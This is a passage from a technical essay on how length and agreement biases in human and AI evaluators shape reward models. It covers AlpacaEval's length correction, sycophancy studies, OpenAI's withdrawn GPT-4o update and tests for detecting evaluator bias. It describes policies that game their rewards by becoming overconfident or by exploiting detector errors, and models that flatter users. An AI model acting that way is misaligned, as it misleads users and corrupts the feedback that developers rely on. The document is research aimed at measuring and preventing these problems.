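Length also distorts tests of finished models. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the benchmark was easy to manipulate. The baseline, a version of GPT-4, won 22.9 percent of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise and 64.3 percent when told to be detailed.

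Their correction adds length to a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choices:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(m + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + c × d)

Here m is the model's advantage over the baseline, ΔL is how much longer its answer is, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the judge. The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so a very large difference in length counts little more than a large one. The last term lets the model's advantage vary with the difficulty d of the instruction. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate to estimate how the model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

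Claude 3 Opus, for example, wrote answers about a third shorter than the baseline's. Its win rate was 29.0 percent before the length correction and 40.4 percent after. In log-odds, these are −0.90 and −0.39, so the length term was about −0.51 if we ignore differences between instructions. If a typical answer was one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's, then tanh(−1) = −0.76 and φ is about −0.51 / −0.76 = 0.67.

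With the correction, the baseline's win rate varied only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent between the concise and detailed versions. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena voters also prefer long answers, so the closer match suggests that the AI judge's preference for them had been stronger.

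The regression can't distinguish answers that lost because they were short from answers that were short because they were bad. Dubois and colleagues exploited this by cutting most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7 percent, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9 percent. Limiting the size of φ lowered the corrected rate to 12.2 percent. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one model's corrected win rate still ranged from 23 to 29 percent when it was asked for different lengths, and argues that for many questions the right length isn't well defined.

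LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied a similar method to Chatbot Arena, adding differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model that ranks the chatbots. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, while none of the three formatting features exceeded 0.031. Controlling for length alone moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 15th. LMSYS warned that length and quality may share a cause, such as step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and better.

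### Do people still prefer long answers?

Votes from 2025 suggest that people prefer longer answers. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, reports that the effects of style were fairly stable over time. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer won 67 percent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival and only 20 percent when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. These raw rates include any real advantage of the models that write more. When Scale AI controlled for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth.

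In Scale AI's regression, users also preferred answers that took longer to load. People probably don't enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggests that users take a delay as a sign of careful thought, or that the regression leaves out some other cause. An omitted cause could make the length coefficient misleading too.

The effect of style also depends on the task. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena found in August 2025 that style affected votes differently when chatbots searched the web, so it went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model for its search leaderboard.

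### Reward models that penalize length

Developers have also tried to remove the preference for length from the reward model. Some train the model to predict length and quality separately. Others adjust a finished model, as in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), which targets length along with paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) argue that corrections for one bias usually generalize poorly. Their reward model instead builds each score from a few factors, which is meant to suppress shortcuts of every kind.

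Some of these efforts have gone too far. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school math problems. For each problem they had a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a wordy version of the correct answer. The ordinary answers averaged under 200 words and the wordy ones 477. An unbiased reward model would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer was ordinary or wordy.

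All five models were biased, but in different directions. An older model based on DeBERTa favored wordy answers. Several newer ones penalized them, sometimes enough to rank a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length. The extra words in this test were mostly padding, so a small penalty would be reasonable, but not one large enough to rank a wrong answer above a correct one. The test doesn't show how often these models penalize useful detail in open-ended answers. Fein and colleagues cite 2025 work by Bu and colleagues, which found that existing corrections for length often overcorrect and hurt performance.

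Fein and colleagues reduced the bias in both directions by editing the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes before producing a score. They averaged the activations for wordy correct answers and for concise ones, and used the difference as a direction p representing wordiness. They then removed the part of each activation h that lies along p, leaving h − (p·h)p. This narrowed the gap between wordy and concise answers without lowering accuracy on the concise ones.

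Even a correction that shortens answers as intended can have side effects. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against one of the same reward models and subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both side effects.

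This probably happened because the policy could no longer gain much by writing more, so it exploited another bias. Fein and colleagues had found that all five reward models preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged one. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning and caveats, which may explain part of the loss. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that its correction had removed a bias instead of shifting it to another feature. They prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show which happened, even if the true reward is known. A developer has to optimize against the corrected reward and examine the resulting answers.

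### Which AI judges favor length

AI judges also differ in whether they prefer long answers. In *Judging the Judges*, most of the five judges preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o penalized filler while still rewarding completeness. The two Gemini judges and the Llama judge favored length regardless of content. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may behave differently.

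Rewarding information instead of length doesn't fully solve the problem, because a detailed answer can be wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges that compare answers about images. The judges were right more than 65 percent of the time when the more informative answer was misleading in 32 percent of pairs, but did only slightly better than guessing when it was misleading in half of them.

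### How much comes from evaluators?

No study cleanly separates how much of the length preference comes from the evaluators and how much the reward model adds. Singhal and colleagues mainly blame the reward models, because the labels favored longer answers only slightly while the scores followed length closely. Their figures allow a rough comparison of the labels and the scores. If scores and lengths follow a bell-shaped joint distribution, we can calculate from their correlation how often the longer answer scores higher.

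| Dataset | Longer answer wins in labels | Correlation of score with length | Longer answer scores higher (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 76% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 69% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 73% |

Measured from 50 percent, the labels' lean toward longer answers is about a fifth as large as the reward model's on WebGPT and about half as large on the other two datasets. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that the reward model amplified the evaluators' preference, because labels are noisy and scores aren't. If evaluators cared only about length and had a 56 percent chance of picking the longer answer in every pair, a perfectly fitted reward model would score the longer answer higher in 100 percent of pairs without exaggerating their preference. The correlations also come from newly generated answers, and the longer ones may really have been better.

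Other evidence for amplification is stronger. On RLCD, most of the correlation between score and length remained after Singhal and colleagues balanced the labels. When their reward models made confident mistakes on the training data, they had nearly always scored the longer answer higher. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between score and length rose as random flips weakened the labels. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) report that five features, including length, had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. Noise alone can't explain that reversal, but the averages don't show the effect of length separately.

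The newer reward models that penalize wordiness add a third source, the developer's corrections. Users in Scale AI's data still favored long answers, so the penalty probably comes from the curated training data rather than users' taste. To separate these sources, researchers would need the evaluators who labeled the training data to judge the same content at several lengths, and a way to decide how much the extra words were worth.

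## Does a preference for agreement average out?

A preference for agreement doesn't average out either, and it is harder to detect than a preference for length. A developer can measure length from the answer alone, but checking for agreement also requires knowing what the user said, since the same answer can agree with one user and contradict another.

### Why balancing opinions doesn't help

Suppose half the users in a dataset believe that raising the minimum wage reduces employment, and the other half believe that it doesn't. Each user asks whether they are right. Evaluators compare two equally good answers, one supporting each view, and their bias adds 0.8 to the log-odds that they choose the answer that agrees with the user.

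| User's belief | "It costs jobs" wins | Agreeing answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| It costs jobs | 69% | 69% |
| It doesn't | 31% | 69% |
| Both groups | 50% | 69% |

The reward model's input includes the user's question as well as the answer, so it learns a bonus of 0.8 for agreement on both sides of the debate. A developer who checks these labels for political slant will still find none. The bias would cancel only if the input left out the user's opinion. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also argues that evaluators can favor agreement with users who hold opposite views on one topic, so a dataset that covers both sides can still train a model to reward agreement.

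Agreement is also often correct. Suppose users are right in 80 percent of cases and evaluators always choose the true answer. The agreeing answer then wins 80 percent of comparisons, so a reward model that had learned only to reward agreement would predict 80 percent of the labels correctly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that a dataset with many valid claims may teach this shortcut even though evaluators chose the agreeing answers because they were true.

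### From labels to a reward for agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* traces the bias from labels to behavior for questions in which the user states a false belief. It divides the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Only a mixed pair, with one answer of each kind, shows which kind evaluators favor. The paper's bias statistic is the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins a mixed pair:

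B = the average over mixed pairs of log(P / (1 − P))

P is the probability that evaluators prefer the agreeing answer in a given pair. If the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and labels are unlimited, B equals the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting answers. Weak optimization then makes agreement more common exactly when B is positive, by the earlier covariance rule.

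Suppose a user believes that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. The policy has one correcting answer and two agreeing answers, which it gives equally often. Evaluators prefer the first agreeing answer to the correction 75 percent of the time (1.10 in log-odds) and the second 40 percent of the time (−0.41). B is the average of these log-odds, 0.35, so the reward model scores agreeing answers 0.35 higher on average than the correction.

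Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a negative B. This could happen if one of the two is mildly reassuring and the other is absurd.

| Agreeing answer | Share of mixed pairs | Wins | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly reassuring | 90% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Absurd | 10% | 1% | −4.60 |
| Average | | 54.1% | −0.09 |

The absurd answer's rare but heavy losses outweigh the reassuring answer's many narrow wins. The paper proves that this can happen no matter how often agreeing answers win, but in practice it matters mainly when they win only a narrow majority of comparisons. In an example like this, agreeing answers could win 90 percent of comparisons and still have a negative B only if the absurd one lost by odds of about 10¹⁹ to 1.

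A negative B is also reassuring only if optimization is weak. In the example, agreement becomes less common when η is below about 0.1. At η = 1, the policy's rate of agreement rises from 50 to 57 percent, because optimization favors the reassuring answer and drops the absurd one.

B can also give the wrong sign when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. In one case constructed in the paper, B is 0.32 but the fitted reward model scores agreeing answers 0.07 lower. A positive B still guarantees a reward for agreement if it exceeds a margin that depends on the fitting error. If the true and fitted win probabilities all lie between δ and 1 − δ, and they differ by ε on average in mixed pairs, the reward difference is at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With probabilities between 10 and 90 percent and an average error of 2 percentage points, the margin is 0.22, so a B of 0.35 is large enough.

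Evaluators might favor agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are a major cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the question also labels the answers. The paper conjectures this but doesn't test it.

### What human preference data reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, found that people's preference labels do favor agreement. The researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF using 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs, then used these features to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, although not always the top one. The effect was modest, since no single feature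 changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to prefer more truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues also compared persuasive answers endorsing 266 common misconceptions with answers correcting them. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a correction without details 95 percent of the time, though a preference for detail could explain much of this result. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45 percent of the time.

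Crowd workers also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the users who held the false beliefs, and they couldn't look anything up, so their errors suggest that they believed persuasive falsehoods, not that they wanted agreement. The endorsements were also unusually persuasive, because Sharma and colleagues picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

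Newer evidence suggests that the preference for agreement is weak and varies between datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI grader to score how strongly answers validated the user in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset with evaluators from five countries. The grader also judged whether each of the user's claims was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how often evaluators preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

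| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. If evaluators simply liked agreement, they should have favored it just as much when the user was wrong. Chatbot Arena fits this prediction, but in HH-RLHF the preference nearly disappears for invalid moral claims, and in Community Alignment it reverses. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so its high figure is consistent with the conjecture about shared mistakes, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test it.

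Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people's labels teach models to flatter. Their figures, unlike the regression by Sharma and colleagues, don't control for other qualities of the answers, so the two studies measure slightly different things. Both find a small average effect, which can still matter if a developer optimizes hard against it.

Sycophancy also has sources other than labels. In the 2023 study, models were sycophantic before reinforcement learning. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models, with no further training. They also trained a small model on scores from an AI judge. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the judge's instructions emphasized values such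 as empathy and supportiveness than when they played these values down. This shows that an AI judge can add to the bias, but the researchers chose values likely to have this effect, so a typical judge may not.

### How often reward models favor agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* measured the reward for agreement directly. It used factual questions where the user either adds a guess, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure", or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all the answers.

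The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30 to 40 percent of the questions, and the correcting answers scored higher on the rest, as a developer would want. These shares were similar for all three reward models, so larger models were no better within this range of sizes.

The 30 to 40 percent figure is only a rough estimate of how often reward models prefer agreement to truth. Instructions to support the user can also make answers warmer or more confident, and the experiment didn't control for tone or length. Some questions had no false belief to correct, such as one that asked for the model's favorite color, where the user guessed blue.

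The paper then tested whether these scores predict what happens under optimization. It divided the questions into those where agreement scored higher and those where correction did. A different language model answered each question N times without special instructions, and the reward model picked the answer it scored highest. As N increased, the chosen answers agreed with the user more often on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

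The same reward model both sorted the questions and picked the answers, so some match was likely. The test is still useful because it shows that scores for answers written to specification can predict how selection will affect another model's ordinary answers. It doesn't show that biased labels caused the scores.

The split between questions may also help explain why earlier results were mixed. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model for best-of-N sampling, the selected answers repeated users' mistakes less often. During reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to adjust its feedback to what the user liked. A reward model that scores agreement higher on some questions and correction higher on others can raise or lower overall sycophancy, depending on the questions.

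### Penalizing agreement

If a developer can detect agreement, the obvious correction is to subtract a penalty λ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the smallest penalty that stops optimization from making agreement more common:

λ = max(0, (1/η) × log(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of e^(ηr) over the starting policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. This penalty gives the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting one.

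Suppose the starting policy agrees with a false belief 30 percent of the time. The table shows how often it would agree after RLHF without a penalty, and what penalty would keep the rate at 30 percent.

| Scores of agreeing answers | Scores of correcting answers | η | Agreement without penalty | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | All 0.5 | 2 | 54% | 0.50 |
| Half 0, half 2 | All 1 | 0.1 | 30.1% | 0.05 |
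| Half 0, half 2 | All 1 | 2 | 62% | 0.66 |

In the last two rows, both kinds of answer have an average score of 1, so a developer who compared only the averages would see no need for a penalty. Under strong optimization, the agreeing answers that score 2 dominate, and the penalty must be larger.

The penalty preserves whatever sycophancy the starting policy had, which is 30 percent in this example. It also requires the developer to know which of the user's beliefs are false, because penalizing all agreement would punish answers that confirm true ones. Calculating a separate λ for every question is impractical, so the paper suggests a single value that prevents an increase on average. The paper doesn't test the penalty, and it warns that a policy may learn to exploit the agreement detector's errors.

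Papadatos and Freedman had tested a similar penalty two years earlier in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activations, then subtracted λ times the probe's output from the reward. They generated 32 answers for each poem in a set and chose λ so that the typical spread of the penalty was three quarters of the spread of the original reward.

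The test used 300 poems, and the user claimed to like or dislike each one. An unbiased model would give equally positive feedback in both cases. Papadatos and Freedman measured how much more often the feedback became more positive when the user claimed to like a poem than when the user claimed to dislike it. This difference grew when they used the original reward to pick the best of up to 32 answers, and shrank when they used the penalized reward.

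The experiment shows that a developer can reduce this form of sycophancy without new preference labels. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* cites it as support, but the two penalties differ. The probe penalizes sycophancy on every question, whether or not the user is wrong, and its λ comes from a fixed ratio instead of the formula. Papadatos and Freedman leave the trade-off between control and performance to later work. It matters because a penalty on one bias can push a policy toward another, as the results on length showed.

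### Do people want agreement?

Preference labels will keep rewarding sycophancy if people prefer it, and two large studies seem to disagree about whether they do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. A preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail two experiments with 1,604 people. In one of those two experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

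People who talked to the approving version rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it 8 to 9 percent more, and were 13 percent more willing to use it again. Afterward they were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologize or make amends.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found no such demand for extra sycophancy. The 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Before some decisions, participants said which way they were leaning and then chatted with an AI system. One version behaved like an ordinary chatbot, and the other had an added instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning.

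Participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03 points). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, although this difference was only marginally significant. The choice of model mattered more, with GPT-5.2 scoring 0.18 points higher on usefulness than the older GPT-4o.

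| | Study of personal conflicts | Study of economic decisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems compared | Approving and disapproving | Ordinary and more sycophantic |
| Topic | The person's own behavior | Mostly money, risk and estimates |
| Exposure | Each person met one version | Each person met both versions |
| Preferred version | Approving | Ordinary, by a small margin |

The ordinary chatbot in the second study was already sycophantic. About 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77 percent for the other version. The study therefore measured whether people want more sycophancy than they get now. The first study measured whether people prefer approval to condemnation, and they could prefer approval because the disapproving AI system was harsh, even if they had no taste for flattery.

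Both results could be correct if people like validation up to a point and then stop wanting more. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to that point, but caution that their results don't show that people dislike sycophancy in itself. The topics may matter too, since people have more reason to want approval of how they treated a friend than of a guess about a company's earnings.

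*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) supports the view that many people want validation. Its 500 participants talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic system received 54.6 percent of the choices, compared with the third expected if all three were equally popular. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. They were also more likely than people who chose the challenging system to say theirs was the easiest to talk to. A preference label that records only which answer a person liked doesn't show which of these reasons led to the choice.

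None of the studies collected ordinary preference labels, in which an evaluator compares two answers to the same question. A preference for agreement also doesn't necessarily make the advice harmful overall. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the ordinary chatbot moved people's choices away from their initial leaning and made them more accurate on tasks with a right answer, compared with a control group without AI. The more sycophantic version had no significant effect on how far apart people's choices were. The two experiments in Cheng and colleagues' preprint compared approval only with disapproval, so the harm found there is relative to a critical AI system, not to having no advice.

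### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28 because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

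The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Because the update combined them, the case doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

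| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests on fixed datasets | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behavior was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI knew of the experts' doubts but released the update because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

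The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied on the same kind of judgment as the new reward. If users give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, they will probably also favor an agreeable model in a trial. A larger trial would have measured that preference more precisely, but it wouldn't have shown whether the answers were good for users. The trial also couldn't show why users liked the update, since they may have been responding to its fresher data or better memory.

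OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and consider warnings from expert testers even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some new versions before release and give direct feedback.

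## What signs show that the noise model has broken down?

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so good results on its other tests revealed little about whether the model was sycophantic. The usual test of a reward model, its accuracy on labels held back from training, likewise reveals little about any evaluator bias. A reward model that has learned the evaluators' bias predicts the held-back labels better, so the bias can raise its accuracy. To detect a bias, a developer needs a test on which biased errors and random errors give different results. Some of these tests need only a few extra labels, while others can't be run until the reward model exists.

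### Repeating comparisons with the answers swapped

A developer can start testing the noise model while evaluators are still labeling. The evaluators judge some pairs twice, and the software swaps the order of the answers in half of these repeats. Random errors would change verdicts equally often with or without the swap, so extra changes in the swapped repeats suggest that position influences the evaluators.

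The repeats in the original order are a necessary baseline, because people often change their minds even when the order stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68 percent of the time. Position may have little to do with such changes, since *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no preference for either position among its human annotators.

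An AI judge can give consistent verdicts on identical repeats and still have a position bias. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), an AI judge picked the same winner in 98.6 percent of 493 identical repeats, but swapping the order of the answers changed 8.5 to 8.8 percent of its verdicts. In one of two studies, the judge leaned toward the second position by about 4 percentage points. In the other, verdicts changed about as often but the average lean was close to zero, so a developer who measured only the average would have missed the effect.

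The direction of the changes matters too. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) reports that a small AI judge, questioned in one particular way, gave consistent verdicts in only 49.6 percent of swapped pairs, close to the 50 percent expected from coin flips. But coin flips favor neither position, and the simpler ways of questioning this judge produced a clear lean toward the second answer.

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) describes how an order effect can invalidate a result. Kirin trained a small program to predict people's choices in the HH-RLHF dataset from a language model's internal activations. An early version of the paper reported 95.2 percent accuracy, but Kirin had always put the preferred reply first in the test. When Kirin reran the test on all 8,552 pairs, accuracy was 94.9 percent with the preferred reply first and 19.2 percent with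 it second. In about three quarters of the pairs, the program picked whichever reply came first.

Kirin separates the effect of content from the effect of order by scoring each pair in both orders. Suppose a positive score means the program picks the first reply, and a pair scores 2 when the preferred reply comes first and 1 when it comes second. Half the difference, 0.5, is the effect of content, and half the sum, 1.5, is the effect of order. The program's accuracy was 64.7 percent when only the content part was used.

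The early version included a check for order effects. Kirin swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found a correlation of −0.94 between the scores in the two orders, which seemed to show that the program was responding to content. But adding the same amount to every score doesn't change a correlation, so the check couldn't detect a constant bonus for the first position.

Even when a judge has a position bias, removing it may not help much. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), balancing the order of the options in a scoring guide clearly improved AI judges' agreement with people in 8 of 12 cases, mainly for the most biased judges. Swapping the order of the answers also can't reveal a preference for length, flattery or anything else in the text, because these features stay with the answer when its position changes.

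### Why agreement can't reveal a shared bias

Developers often treat agreement between evaluators as a sign of good labels. If two evaluators each independently pick answer A with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The table applies this formula to the evaluators from the earlier examples. The better answer always has a reward one unit higher, and it is two units longer in half of the pairs and two units shorter in the other half.

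| Evaluators | Agree with each other | Pick the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 60.7% | 73.1% |
| Flip 20% of labels at random | 53.8% | 63.9% |
| Favor length | 70.7% | 64.3% |

When evaluators share a preference for longer responses, they agree more often but their labels become less accurate, whereas carelessness lowers agreement. A developer who kept the evaluators with the highest agreement would therefore select for this bias.

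The same figures apply to one evaluator who judges each pair twice. Liu and colleagues recommend repeating pairs to detect carelessness, because this requires no experts and doesn't penalize people for unusual tastes. Their model assumes that an evaluator either judges carefully or chooses at random, so someone who always picks the longer answer would pass the check with a perfect score.

Some measures of agreement also miss biases that evaluators don't share. Correlation, for example, ignores differences in how strictly people rate. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people's ratings correlated weakly, at 0.17 to 0.18, and their average ratings ranged from 2.86 to 4.35. Krippendorff's alpha, which counts differences in strictness as disagreement, was 0.014, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. These differences would cancel if each person compared two answers, so a low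 alpha for ratings doesn't necessarily predict bad preference labels. A high alpha doesn't rule out a bias that the evaluators share.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that tests of reward models can also miss the bias when the test labels come from the same workforce as the training labels. They hypothesize that evaluators under strain prefer answers that validate the user's feelings, and they propose an audit that looks for changes in the labels over time rather than disagreement. With timestamps and evaluator IDs, a developer could check whether the preference for validation grows as evaluators see more distressing material, and whether many evaluators shift at once. Labels that stayed stable after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions would count against the hypothesis.

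Outsiders rarely have these records, so the proposal also includes a test of finished models. It uses 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, with at least five answers per model. One measure is (V + 1)/(R + 1), where V is the number of sentences that validate the user and R is the number that suggest help or a next step. An answer with five validating sentences and one suggestion scores 3. If strain affected the labels, the ratio should be high for distressed users and ordinary for neutral questions, whereas general training for warmth should raise it for all prompts.

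The audit has no results yet. The planned pilot will compare three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3, to test whether the measurements are reliable. Even a clear pattern wouldn't show that strain caused it, because a company may deliberately train a model to comfort distressed users.

### Comparing labels with an expert set

An outside reference can expose a bias that evaluators share. Experts relabel a random sample of pairs, ideally with more time and better sources, and the developer examines where the new labels differ from the originals. In *Play Favorites* (2025), for example, a more experienced team relabeled 210 items to check the ordinary annotators.

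Suppose experts relabel 200 pairs and prefer the longer answer in half of them. They disagree with the original label on 74 pairs, the rate at which Anthropic's researchers disagreed with its crowd workers. If the original evaluators' errors were random, they should have picked the longer answer in about 37 of those 74 pairs. If they chose the longer answer 10 percentage points more often than the experts overall, the 74 disagreements would split 47 to 27. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3 percent of the time. A 5-point difference would produce a split of 42 to 32, which could easily be chance. The developer would need about 600 pairs to detect a difference that small.

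When experts prefer the longer answer in most pairs, even random errors will favor the shorter answer more often than the longer one. The developer then has to compare the observed split of errors with that expected imbalance rather than with an even split.

Checking each evaluator individually takes many more expert labels than checking for a bias that the whole workforce shares. Liu and colleagues estimate that, on three of four preference datasets, identifying a careless annotator takes 100 to 500 expert-checked labels, because so many of the comparisons are close. For an annotator who produces 1,000 labels a week, experts would have to redo 10% to 50% of a week's work. One expert-labeled set is enough to look for a shared bias, which is also more dangerous than an individual one.

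Experts have biases too. If they like confident answers as much as crowd workers do, comparing the two groups' labels won't reveal that bias.

### Prediction errors and learning curves

After fitting a reward model, a developer can check whether its prediction errors follow a pattern. The prediction error for a pair is the label, 1 or 0, minus the model's predicted probability that the label is 1. If evaluators' errors are random, prediction errors should not be correlated with length, tone or any other feature.

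In the example with the two kinds of pairs, a model that can't detect length predicts the same win rate for the better answer whether that answer is longer or shorter, so its errors correlate strongly with length. But an ordinary reward model learns the evaluators' preference for length, so its errors show no pattern.

The test therefore needs predictions that can't contain the bias, such as those of a model trained on expert labels. Predictions from Chatbot Arena's ranking model also work, because its inputs include which chatbots competed but not their answers. Even then, a correlation with answer length may mean that longer answers are better.

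A small sample can show a bias in the wrong direction. In the early version of the paper, Kirin found that rejected replies were longer on average in 500 pairs from HH-RLHF. Across all 8,552 test pairs, the longer reply was preferred 52.9 percent of the time.

A learning curve plots the model's accuracy against the number of training labels. To interpret it, a developer needs to know the highest accuracy any model could reach. The repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* show how to estimate this. If every pair is equally hard and evaluators choose the more popular answer with probability p, they repeat their choice with probability p² + (1 − p)². A repeat rate of 68 percent therefore means that p is 0.8 and that no model could predict more than 80 percent of such labels. If some pairs are clear and others are toss-ups, the same repeat rate implies a lower maximum, though not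 one below 68 percent.

With that ceiling, a curve that flattens at 75 percent accuracy is no cause for concern. One that flattens at 60 percent suggests that the model is missing something. The model may be too small, the evaluators may be responding to something that isn't in its inputs, or their preferences may form cycles that no set of scores can reproduce. The estimate needs more than 75 repeats, however, because 75 leave a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points.

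A bias that the model can learn doesn't flatten the curve early. In the length example, it raises the highest possible accuracy on the evaluators' labels from 73.1 to 78.8 percent, because biased choices are easier to predict. But the reward model ranks the better answer first in only half the pairs, however many labels it has. A developer can detect this by plotting a second curve for accuracy on the expert set. If the first curve reaches its maximum while the second levels off well below the experts' own consistency, more labels of the same kind won't help.

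### Signs in the fitted β

Other tests examine the rationality coefficient β by having evaluators choose between answers whose rewards the developer already knows. If the noise model holds, a single value of β should fit every set of choices about equally well. It does not for the evaluator who favors length. Suppose the better answer leads by one unit of reward in three sets of calibration pairs.

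| Better answer | Best-fitting β |
|---|---|
| Two units longer | 2.6 |
| Same length | 1.0 |
| Two units shorter | 0 |

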